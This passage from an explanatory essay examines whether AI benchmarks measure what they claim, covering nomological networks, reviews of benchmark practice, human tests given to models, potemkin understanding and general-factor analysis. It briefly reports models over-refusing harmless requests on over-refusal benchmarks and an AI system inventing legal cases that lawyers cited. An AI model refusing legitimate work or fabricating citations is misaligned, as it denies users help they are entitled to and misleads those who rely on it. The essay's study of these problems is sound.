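- Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest on average and people with a psychopathic personality lowest, with depressed patients and "normal" people between them.
- Its correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible.

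The last result is evidence against the idea that the test measures ambition, which should be related to career aims. A theory of anxiety would predict the other results. None of these observations is the true measure of anxiety, and several are quite poor measures. The case for the test comes from how well the whole pattern fits the theory.

Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predicted relations a nomological network. The network also defines the construct, so anxiety is whatever has these relations to things such as sweating, shocks and diagnoses. As evidence accumulates, people can come to trust a test more than the standard that first justified it. Binet's intelligence scale gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and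 asked what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as a legitimate way of lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and compare it to the thermometer replacing the sense of touch.

If two tests meant to measure the same construct fail to correlate, either test could be flawed, or the theory that they should correlate could be wrong.

### Kane's alternative

Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. In Kane's approach, a tester spells out the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to an interpretation or decision, then looks for evidence for each link. The four claims that lead from the Korean exam to general intelligence form such a chain, as does a company's reasoning when it picks a model to fill in tax forms because of the model's mathematics score. The company needs evidence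 that the score predicts accurate forms, which it can get without a theory of mathematical ability.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben argues for using nomological networks with language models. He objects that Messick and Kane's approach offers little help in saying what "reasoning" is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network as their foundation, so the two approaches are compatible and the choice depends on the claim. The tax firm can manage with Kane's approach alone, but someone who claims that a model can reason is making a claim about a construct and needs to explain what that construct is.

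A third approach, from Denny Borsboom, is stricter than the other two, since it counts a test as valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for now, because researchers who examine the insides of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing as broad as reasoning.

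### A network for reasoning

Freiesleben's worked example shows what a benchmark for reasoning would require.

1. **Define the network.** He takes it from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places reasoning among other broad abilities and breaks it down into narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism. The theory predicts that reasoning goes with working memory, and he adds the expectation that it is independent of emotional intelligence.
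2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** One item might ask for the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items must represent the task fairly, and the model must not have trained on them. A second, independently built benchmark for the same task should give similar results. If anyone means to use the score to predict performance elsewhere, they have to check that it does.
3. **Combine and compare.** A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the tasks. Researchers compute this for many models, do the same for the other abilities, and see whether the correlations match the network.
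4. **Resolve conflicts.** If the correlations don't match, either the benchmarks or the network must change.

Some studies suggest that models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the two are correlated in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. But the assumed network of relations between abilities might be wrong for machines, and changing it changes what "reasoning" means. Two laboratories with different networks could both say that a model reasons well and mean different things.

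The obvious objection to using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is that it describes people. Freiesleben grants that a network for language models may end up looking different, but defends the human theory as a starting point because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. That is a good reason to hold the word to human standards, but not to expect machines to meet them. A mismatch may be the method's most informative result, because it would correct readers who assume that a model has the abilities that normally accompany reasoning in people.

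Researchers using this method can also give a language model as many tests as they can pay for. Cronbach and Meehl did not have this advantage with students, because psychologists struggle to get the same person to sit dozens of tests.

### What benchmark designers do

Few designers do anything like this. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out most of those. From the remainder, 29 experts picked out 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

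They found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. Around half of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (The main text gives 47.8 percent, but the counts in the appendix come to slightly more than half.) Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

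The 53.4 percent figure is generous because it includes papers whose evidence was the designers' suggestion that their tasks captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2 percent compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is the most basic check in a nomological network.

Bean and colleagues had a single expert review most of the papers. Two experts read each paper in a sample of 46 and agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. It is still the best available review of academic practice up to 2024, and the gaps are too large for imprecise coding to explain.

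Psychologists have not always followed their own advice either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Checking benchmarks against each other

In September 2026 a different group did something close to Freiesleben's third step with existing benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that had saturated or ranked the models unreliably. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly and benchmarks for different concepts ranked them differently. Because few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, they compared groups of benchmarks and did not treat any single one as the standard.

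Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension passed the first check but failed the second. On average, two benchmarks for different abilities agreed as closely as two for the same ability, with summarisation as the exception. The benchmarks consistently measure something, but the results give no reason to call it reasoning in one case and knowledge in another. One possible explanation is that a single general ability affects all the scores. The analysis did not try to remove its effect.

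Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a language model as the judge, whereas testing the same concept did not predict similar rankings. Agreement between benchmarks is less convincing when they share an assumption, such as this way of marking answers.

Comparing model rankings across benchmarks also showed that some benchmarks were mislabelled. Companies often report accuracy on the BBQ benchmark as evidence that a model is free of social bias. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

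### Known groups, when one group is missing

Cronbach and Meehl describe another check that needs no perfect standard. If two groups ought to differ on a construct, their scores should differ too. Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave tested a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't attend. Some people go to church reluctantly, so nobody expected the scores to separate the groups perfectly. But if the groups had scored the same, there would have been serious reason to doubt that the questionnaire measured attitudes to the church.

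For machine intelligence, the unintelligent group is easy to assemble. Nearly everyone agrees that a program that guesses at random, a program that always picks option C, and ELIZA are unintelligent. If they do well on a reasoning benchmark, the benchmark is bad. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA in this way.

The agreed positive cases are all human. Some researchers would add the best language models, but the test is supposed to determine whether those belong. A designer can therefore show that educated adults pass and ELIZA fails, but this is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. People differ from ELIZA in many ways, and a test that detected any one of them, perhaps even the number of typing errors, would separate the two groups perfectly.

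The two groups also don't supply the pass rates that Bayes' rule requires. Human scores show how often capable people pass, but a capable machine might fail for reasons that wouldn't affect a person. Desai and colleagues, for example, had to discard four benchmarks because the required answer format had distorted the rankings. ELIZA's scores give the pass rate for ELIZA alone, but the calculation needs the rate for systems that produce fluent, well-informed answers and still lack the ability, and nobody has an agreed collection of those.

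The problem is smaller for narrower constructs. Everyone accepts that a pocket calculator can multiply, so a multiplication benchmark can be checked against a machine already known to have the ability. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. The problem is greatest for claims about general intelligence, because that construct is the broadest.

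Designers could also check whether a benchmark ranks machines in an expected order. Early intelligence testers chose questions that older children answered correctly more often, without knowing which individual children were bright. Similarly, designers might expect larger models to outscore smaller ones from the same family. But Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question that correlated as highly as 0.95 with age, and a benchmark that only tracked model size would be suspect for the same reason.

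### Iteration when the systems keep changing

Seventy-five years passed between De Luc's mixtures and Regnault's published results, and mercury expanded in the same way throughout. Language models change every few months, so by the time researchers have worked out what a benchmark measures, the models they studied may be obsolete and the new ones may all score near the top.

Desai and colleagues split their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and repeated the analysis on each group. Eight of their nine main results held in both. The ninth was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models. This is encouraging evidence that the relations between benchmarks, which make up a network, can outlast a change of generation. Unfortunately, much of what stayed the same was a failure, since benchmarks for different abilities were no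 easier to tell apart among the newer models.

Testers have also improved an instrument and a concept together in at least one case. Refusal benchmarks give a model credit for turning down harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything can get a perfect score. Researchers noticed this gap and wrote over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. If the two kinds of benchmark measure different things, cautious models should do well on the first and badly on the second. Desai and colleagues found this pattern in both generations of models, with an average correlation of −0.42.

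Old models can serve as fixed points, much as melting ice did for thermometers. If a model's weights have been published, anyone can keep a copy and run it again years later. Desai and colleagues suggest that designers test a new benchmark on some of the models in their public dataset and see where it fits among existing benchmarks. This would link new benchmarks to old ones with little effort, but only within the stored models' range of ability. Those models may all score zero on a benchmark hard enough for the latest systems, which would leave its designer in Wedgwood's position, with no trusted instrument for that range.

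Iteration can therefore work for machines if the construct is narrow enough that people notice when a test goes wrong, as they did with refusal. It is much less likely to work soon for general intelligence. Physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury and air expand as they do, but nobody has a comparable theory of why language models score as they do. The companies that build models also have a stake in the benchmark scores, which they can see and train for, a problem physicists did not face with mercury.

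## Giving machines tests calibrated on people

Most well-known tests of machine ability began as tests for people, and the evidence about what the scores mean also comes from people. An exam contains only a tiny sample of the questions an examiner could ask, but it works on students because they go wrong in a few predictable ways. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will get 26 for 52 − 38 and make the same mistake in every similar sum, so a teacher can find the problem with one or two of them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams in general depend on mistakes being predictable in this way. A good examiner picks questions that students with any of the usual misunderstandings will get wrong. Machines may have other misunderstandings, which those questions would miss.

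Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, gets much of its meaning from the people who take it. Each question asks the test-taker to pick the missing piece of a pattern or a grid of patterns. According to Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, John Raven arranged the questions by difficulty so that someone who fails one question will probably fail the harder ones after it. Psychologists trust the test because people's scores on it correlate highly with their scores on other common intelligence tests. Both the order of difficulty and the correlation are facts about how people perform. By 2023, researchers had trained neural networks that outscored humans on similar puzzles under some conditions. But these networks did much worse when the same abstract rules appeared in puzzles that looked different, so they had learned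 something narrower than the rules.

### A student project that passed IQ tests

A much simpler program had done well on IQ tests twenty years earlier. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and Sanghi and Dowe published the results in 2003. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes it as about 960 lines of code plus a list of 25,143 words. It could handle two types of question: finding the missing letter or number in a series, and adding a beginning or ending that completes several words.

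For number series, the program checked for a few standard patterns. In 7, 10, 13, 16 the gap is always 3. In 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 the gaps are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. From the third gap on, each is the sum of the previous two, so the next gap is 13 and the answer is 32. On every other type of question, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the score expected from random guessing. The program still scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

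This was the kind of special-purpose program that Legg and Hutter warned about. Testers can't fix the problem by keeping only the questions that best indicate general ability in people, because series completion is one of the better indicators.

The program was above average only on some tests, and a broader set of questions would have revealed this. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a similar challenge for IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Intelligence researchers would write new tests for it, and Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed kinds of tests that its programmers had not seen in advance.

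Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought this would turn into an arms race. As programmers improved their programs, the psychologists would look for questions that the new versions couldn't answer, and would soon be choosing questions simply because machines failed them. Websites already do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must type to prove they are human. People can read distorted letters with almost no thought, so a program's failure to read them is weak evidence about its intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe such tests as tests of humanity.

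Another option is to decide how hard a question is without relying on human results. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped to design the C-test, a set of series questions whose difficulty was calculated based on the length of the shortest program that could generate each series. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. But even with difficulty defined mathematically, the simple student program scored slightly better than humans on this test too.

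Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that machines vary too much for a test to assume anything about them. An IQ of 100 means average for a reference group of people, and machines have no comparable group. Anyone can also write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right, and Raven's scale doesn't work for such a program. For a machine that nobody knows anything about, they want universal tests, valid for any person, animal or machine. In 2012 they expected such tests to take decades to develop.

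### The same score from a different source

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make a more recent argument against human tests for AI in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. A heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. Sühr and colleagues think an IQ score or a personality profile for a language model may be just as meaningless, and they give two reasons.

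The first problem is population mismatch. Test developers choose and score their questions using answers from a defined group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model doesn't belong to that group. The same problem can arise among people, as it would if young children were given a university entrance test. The second problem is construct mismatch. Psychologists arrived at traits such as extraversion by studying how people differ from one another, and language models may not differ in the same ways. Testers could in principle fix a population mismatch by recalibrating the test on machines, but that wouldn't help if machines don't have the trait the test is meant to measure.

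Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test works the same way in two groups, called measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here X is the score on the test, ξ (xi) is the trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Suppose two students are equally good at mathematics, but one is still learning English. If that student is less likely to solve a wordy problem, the problem lacks measurement invariance, and their scores on it can't be used to compare their mathematical ability. The two Korean exam questions that Perplexity left blank had a similar flaw.

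Nobody can observe the trait directly, so psychologists test for invariance by looking at patterns in the answers. In the simplest model, the answer to question i is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where α is a baseline, ε is noise and λ, the loading, shows how strongly the trait affects the answer. If a question has different loadings in two groups, it isn't measuring the same thing equally well in both.

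Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire calibrated on people. Agreeing with one of its statements, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, in this case 36 percent. When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6 percent.

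They also show why it isn't enough for a machine's average score to look human. Personality questionnaires usually contain pairs of opposite statements, and testers reverse the scores for one statement in each pair. If a model answers "agree a little" to everything, it scores 4 out of 5 on half the statements and 2 out of 5 on the rest, for an average of 3. In one large reference sample, people's averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gave every statement the same answer could appear to have an ordinary personality.

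The GPT-4 experiment illustrates the method better than it supports conclusions about machines in general. A hundred runs of one model differ only by chance, whereas 470 people have different personalities, so there may have been very little variation in open-mindedness for the analysis to detect. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. Personality tests are also easy to criticise because a habit of agreeing slightly with every statement can affect the scores, whereas it wouldn't help anyone answer a hard mathematics question.

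Anyone who reads a machine's exam result on the human scale is assuming that the exam measures the same thing in machines as in people (invariance), usually without having checked. The same assumption can fail when people compare one machine with another. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average considerably by giving it extra training in law, and it would be strange to call that an increase in general intelligence.

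### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument about exams mathematically. They start with the set 𝒳 of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The human set, ℱₕ, contains all the interpretations that people might have, and every member except f* is a way a person could misunderstand the concept.

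A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that only a person with the correct interpretation would label correctly:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

"Minimal" means that the test would stop working if the examiner removed any of the strings.

Their running example is the haiku, which they define as a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people can misunderstand this in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three lines totalling 17 syllables, and some accept any three-line poem. The table adds an imaginary machine that accepts any poem that contains a rare word and labels the rest correctly. Each cell gives the label that someone with that interpretation would choose.

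| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem in everyday words | A 6-6-5 poem in everyday words | A 6-6-5 poem containing "petrichor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| 5-8-5 | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Any 17 syllables | invalid | valid | valid | valid |
| Any three lines | invalid | valid | valid | valid |
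| Imaginary machine | valid | valid | invalid | valid |

The definition alone is a keystone set, because everyone who misunderstands the haiku rejects it. The two poems in everyday words also form a keystone set. People who think the pattern is 5-8-5 misjudge the 5-7-5 poem, and the other two groups misjudge the 6-6-5 poem. An examiner could test a person with either the definition or the two poems and be sure of the result.

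The machine passes both tests and still gets the last poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly fake fronts. A potemkin is any string that a system mislabels even though it labels the whole keystone set correctly.

Their main result is that if ℱₗ is the set of interpretations that language models might have, a keystone test is valid for language models if ℱₗ = ℱₕ, because the test then already catches every misunderstanding a model could have. If even one model has potemkin understanding, that keystone test is not valid for language models. The proof is trivial, but the result is useful because it shows what an examiner assumes when giving a human exam to a machine. Experiments are needed to find out whether models break that assumption.

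### Defining a concept and using it

For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven language models to define each one and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task:

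- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example fitted the concept. For instance, it might have to say whether two words form a slant rhyme, meaning that they nearly rhyme.
- **Generating.** It wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** It changed an example so that it would fit the concept or stop fitting it, perhaps by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

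Mancoridis and colleagues report the failures as a "potemkin rate", which was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 equal to guessing. The models therefore got about 27.5 percent of the classifications wrong. The other two figures are plain error rates, so the models made the fewest mistakes when classifying, even though that task has the highest potemkin rate.

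Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate for generating, at 0.23, and Qwen2-VL had the highest, at 0.62. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so the individual rates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.09.

Some failures are hard to imagine from a person. GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it had to use the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked afterwards, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

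To find out how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, say which it was. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, the average inconsistency was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did far better, at 0.03 and 0.04.

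A second procedure gave less encouraging results for those two models. It started with MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five new questions on the same concept, answered each one, and then graded an answer in a separate conversation. It also graded slightly wrong answers that it had written on purpose, which tested whether it approved everything. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, meaning that about 31 percent of the grades were wrong. O3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 0.50. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the procedure misses cases where a model approves its own mistake.

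The results do show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. Whether they show misunderstandings that no human could have is less clear, for several reasons:

- The formal definition has no room for slips. An interpretation is a fixed function, so a single wrong label is enough to count as misunderstanding. A person who understands haikus can still miscount syllables, and so can a model.
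- Some tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One game theory task called for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes with no number repeated. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would make mistakes on that.
- Some of the right answers were matters of opinion. For psychological biases, models read Reddit posts by people wondering whether they were overreacting, and had to say whether the writer showed a particular bias. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority opinion became the right answer.
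- The researchers did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. They also graded the definitions themselves.

A human comparison group would help with most of these problems. If people who could define the concepts also got 27 percent of the classifications wrong, the experiment would show only that the tasks were hard.

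### Easy questions for current models

The seven models in the main experiment are now old, so their error rates are not good evidence about the best models in late 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*. They note that models have produced breakthroughs in mathematics but still occasionally fail at tasks that people find simple. One task on the test is to count the coffee mugs in a photograph. In a person, success in advanced mathematics would be more than enough evidence of the ability to do this.

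Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with a starting question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when they got credit for succeeding at least once over repeated attempts, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across both repeated attempts and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of the smaller models did much worse, and one scored 80 points lower for consistency than for succeeding at least once.

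Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model or person that is right 97 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues selected tasks that most people can do, but that doesn't mean most people would get every version right every time.

Visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31 percent of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A mathematician with poor eyesight might also miscount objects in an image, and we wouldn't take that as a sign of poor mathematics. These failures are good evidence that a model's abilities don't go together in the way a person's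 do, but they are not evidence that it misunderstands counting.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to CAPTCHAs applies here too. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would seem absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, and they present the result as a measure of reliability. But because they selected questions that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The test also doesn't require models to define a concept before using it, so it can't show whether the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues found has closed.

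### How much the argument rules out

The most practical reply is that human tests still predict useful things. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model which gets 95 percent of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on similar questions. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably on related tasks, at least when the models have trained on the same data. That may be enough for someone choosing a model to answer exam-style questions.

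However, people usually want to predict something else. A bar exam is useful because people who pass it tend to have other skills that lawyers need but the exam doesn't test. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and Sühr and colleagues worry that news of this kind encourages misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. One incident doesn't show that bar exam scores are useless for judging machines. A law firm could test whether models with higher scores invent fewer cases. Until someone does, the exam's track record with people is a poor reason to trust a model's legal work.

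Another reply is that people also fail to apply what they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a definition may not be enough, since we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before giving credit for understanding it. They therefore ran a simulation with a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. It then had to get ten further examples right to count as understanding the concept. The extra requirements improved the results only modestly.

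This simulation addresses the complaint that their keystone was too easy, but doesn't account for slips. If a model has a 10 percent chance of a careless mistake on each question, it will get ten in a row right only about 35 percent of the time, however many it got right beforehand. To separate slips from misunderstandings, researchers would have to give the same questions repeatedly, because a real misunderstanding should produce the same wrong answer each time, while a slip happens only sometimes.

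A third reply is that the argument holds machines to a human standard of error. Mancoridis and colleagues write that benchmarks are valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Taken literally, this would make benchmarks invalid for a machine with no misunderstandings, even though its score on any of them would correctly indicate that it understood the concepts.

The "only if" doesn't follow from the mathematics. A keystone test is valid if the two sets are equal, but it is also valid under the weaker condition that every misunderstanding a machine might have leads to at least one wrong answer on the test. In the haiku example, a machine could have any number of bizarre beliefs about poetry without invalidating the test, as long as each of them made it mislabel the definition. The examiner therefore has to choose questions that catch the mistakes machines make,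 whether or not humans make them too.

This makes the task of test designers clearer, though not easy. Teachers know the common misunderstandings because they have seen many students make them, and designers of tests for machines need a similar collection of machines' mistakes. Kelly and colleagues began theirs with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. But Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, many of them variants of a few originals. New models also appear so quickly that a collection of mistakes soon goes out of date. When Google launched Humanity's First Exam, it opened a three-week public competition, with $50,000 in prizes, to find more everyday questions that the latest models get wrong.

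## Whether scores on many tests reveal one general ability

Researchers can also calibrate machine tests against each other, using only machines' scores. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that all the tests draw on a single general ability. Later studies put the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different abilities rank language models in much the same order, so perhaps models have a general ability too.

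### How factor analysis finds a common factor

Factor analysis is the standard way to find out whether a few hidden quantities could account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Reading | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 40 |

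The correlation between reading and maths is 0.8, and coding has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. If a single factor produces all three correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, which show how strongly the factor affects each test:

$$\lambda_R \lambda_M = 0.8, \qquad \lambda_R \lambda_C = 0.6, \qquad \lambda_M \lambda_C = 0.6$$

Solving gives loadings of about 0.89 for both reading and maths and 0.67 for coding. The square of each loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor explains, which is 80 percent for reading and maths, 45 percent for coding, and 68 percent on average.

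With three tests, a single factor has three loadings, which can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so it was very likely to fit here. With twelve tests, 12 loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, so a single factor can fail much more easily. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the models perform well, because the correlations and loadings would stay the same if every score were ten points lower.

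The result also depends on which models take the tests. Among C, D and E alone, models with higher maths scores have lower coding scores, and the correlation between the two is −1. Anyone who tested only those three would find no general factor.

### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023) conducted an early large study of real models, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. For the final version, they downloaded scores for 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024. They removed near-duplicates and models no longer on the site, which left 591. They then sorted questions from four benchmarks into 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematical knowledge and specialised knowledge, such as law and medicine.

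All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in typical studies of people.

The tests may partly explain why the pattern is stronger than in people. Half of them had 300 or more questions, so luck affected the scores less than it would in a short human test. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also quite similar. Nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. None of the twelve covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

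Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in people, but that structure did not fit the data. They settled on a general factor and a second factor that combined knowledge and reading. They found this structure by exploring the data, so it needs checking on other AI models.

They named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". An intelligence test is supposed to present unfamiliar problems, and a language model may already have learned what it needs from its training data. If so, the factor would represent achievement. Achievement scores can also rise together. Marks in different school subjects do, for example, partly because some pupils have had better schooling.

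### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Larger models tend to do better at everything. In the sample of 591 models, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals, so they share training data and inherit similar strengths. And if developers all aim at the same popular benchmarks, those that put in more money and effort will raise several scores at once.

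*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, estimates how much of the pattern is due to model size. Kearns predicted each model's scores from its size and analysed what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 (summarised in Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*), so size explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. However, if larger models score better because they are more capable in general, correcting for size also removes some of the ability that researchers are looking for.

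The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a deeper objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that scores can fit a single factor even when no single ability lies behind them. Suppose there are 1,000 small skills, and having one of them makes a model no more likely to have any other. Each test draws on 730 skills picked at random, and a model's score is the number of those skills it has. Any two tests will then have about 533 skills in common (0.73 × 730), so the correlation between them will be about

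$$\frac{533}{730} \approx 0.73$$

This matches the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Factor analysis would produce a general factor that explains 73 percent of the variance, but the models in this example have only many unrelated skills. The factor would appear because the tests happen to overlap.

In Thomson's example, a high factor score would still show that a model has many of the 1,000 skills, and the model would probably do well on another test that draws on them. But the score would be no reason to expect success on a task that needs other skills, and teaching the model one skill would not improve the rest. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish this situation from one in which a single ability drives performance on every test.

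Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu reports that one study of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors, and another of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. The number depends on the models and on the rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count.

### Predicting results on new tasks

A stricter check is to predict results that played no part in the analysis. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, do this for individual questions. They describe the demands of each question and then look at how a single model's performance changes as those demands rise, rather than extracting factors from the scores of many models.

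1. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 4, and each further level means a tenth as many. One example is a logic puzzle with four statements about how groups labelled A to E overlap, such as "all A are B", and it asks how A relates to E. It might be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other people's minds.
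2. **Rate the model.** For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half the questions right.
3. **Predict.** For each model, a standard machine-learning program learns from the ratings which questions the model tends to get right. It then estimates the model's chance of success on questions it has not seen.

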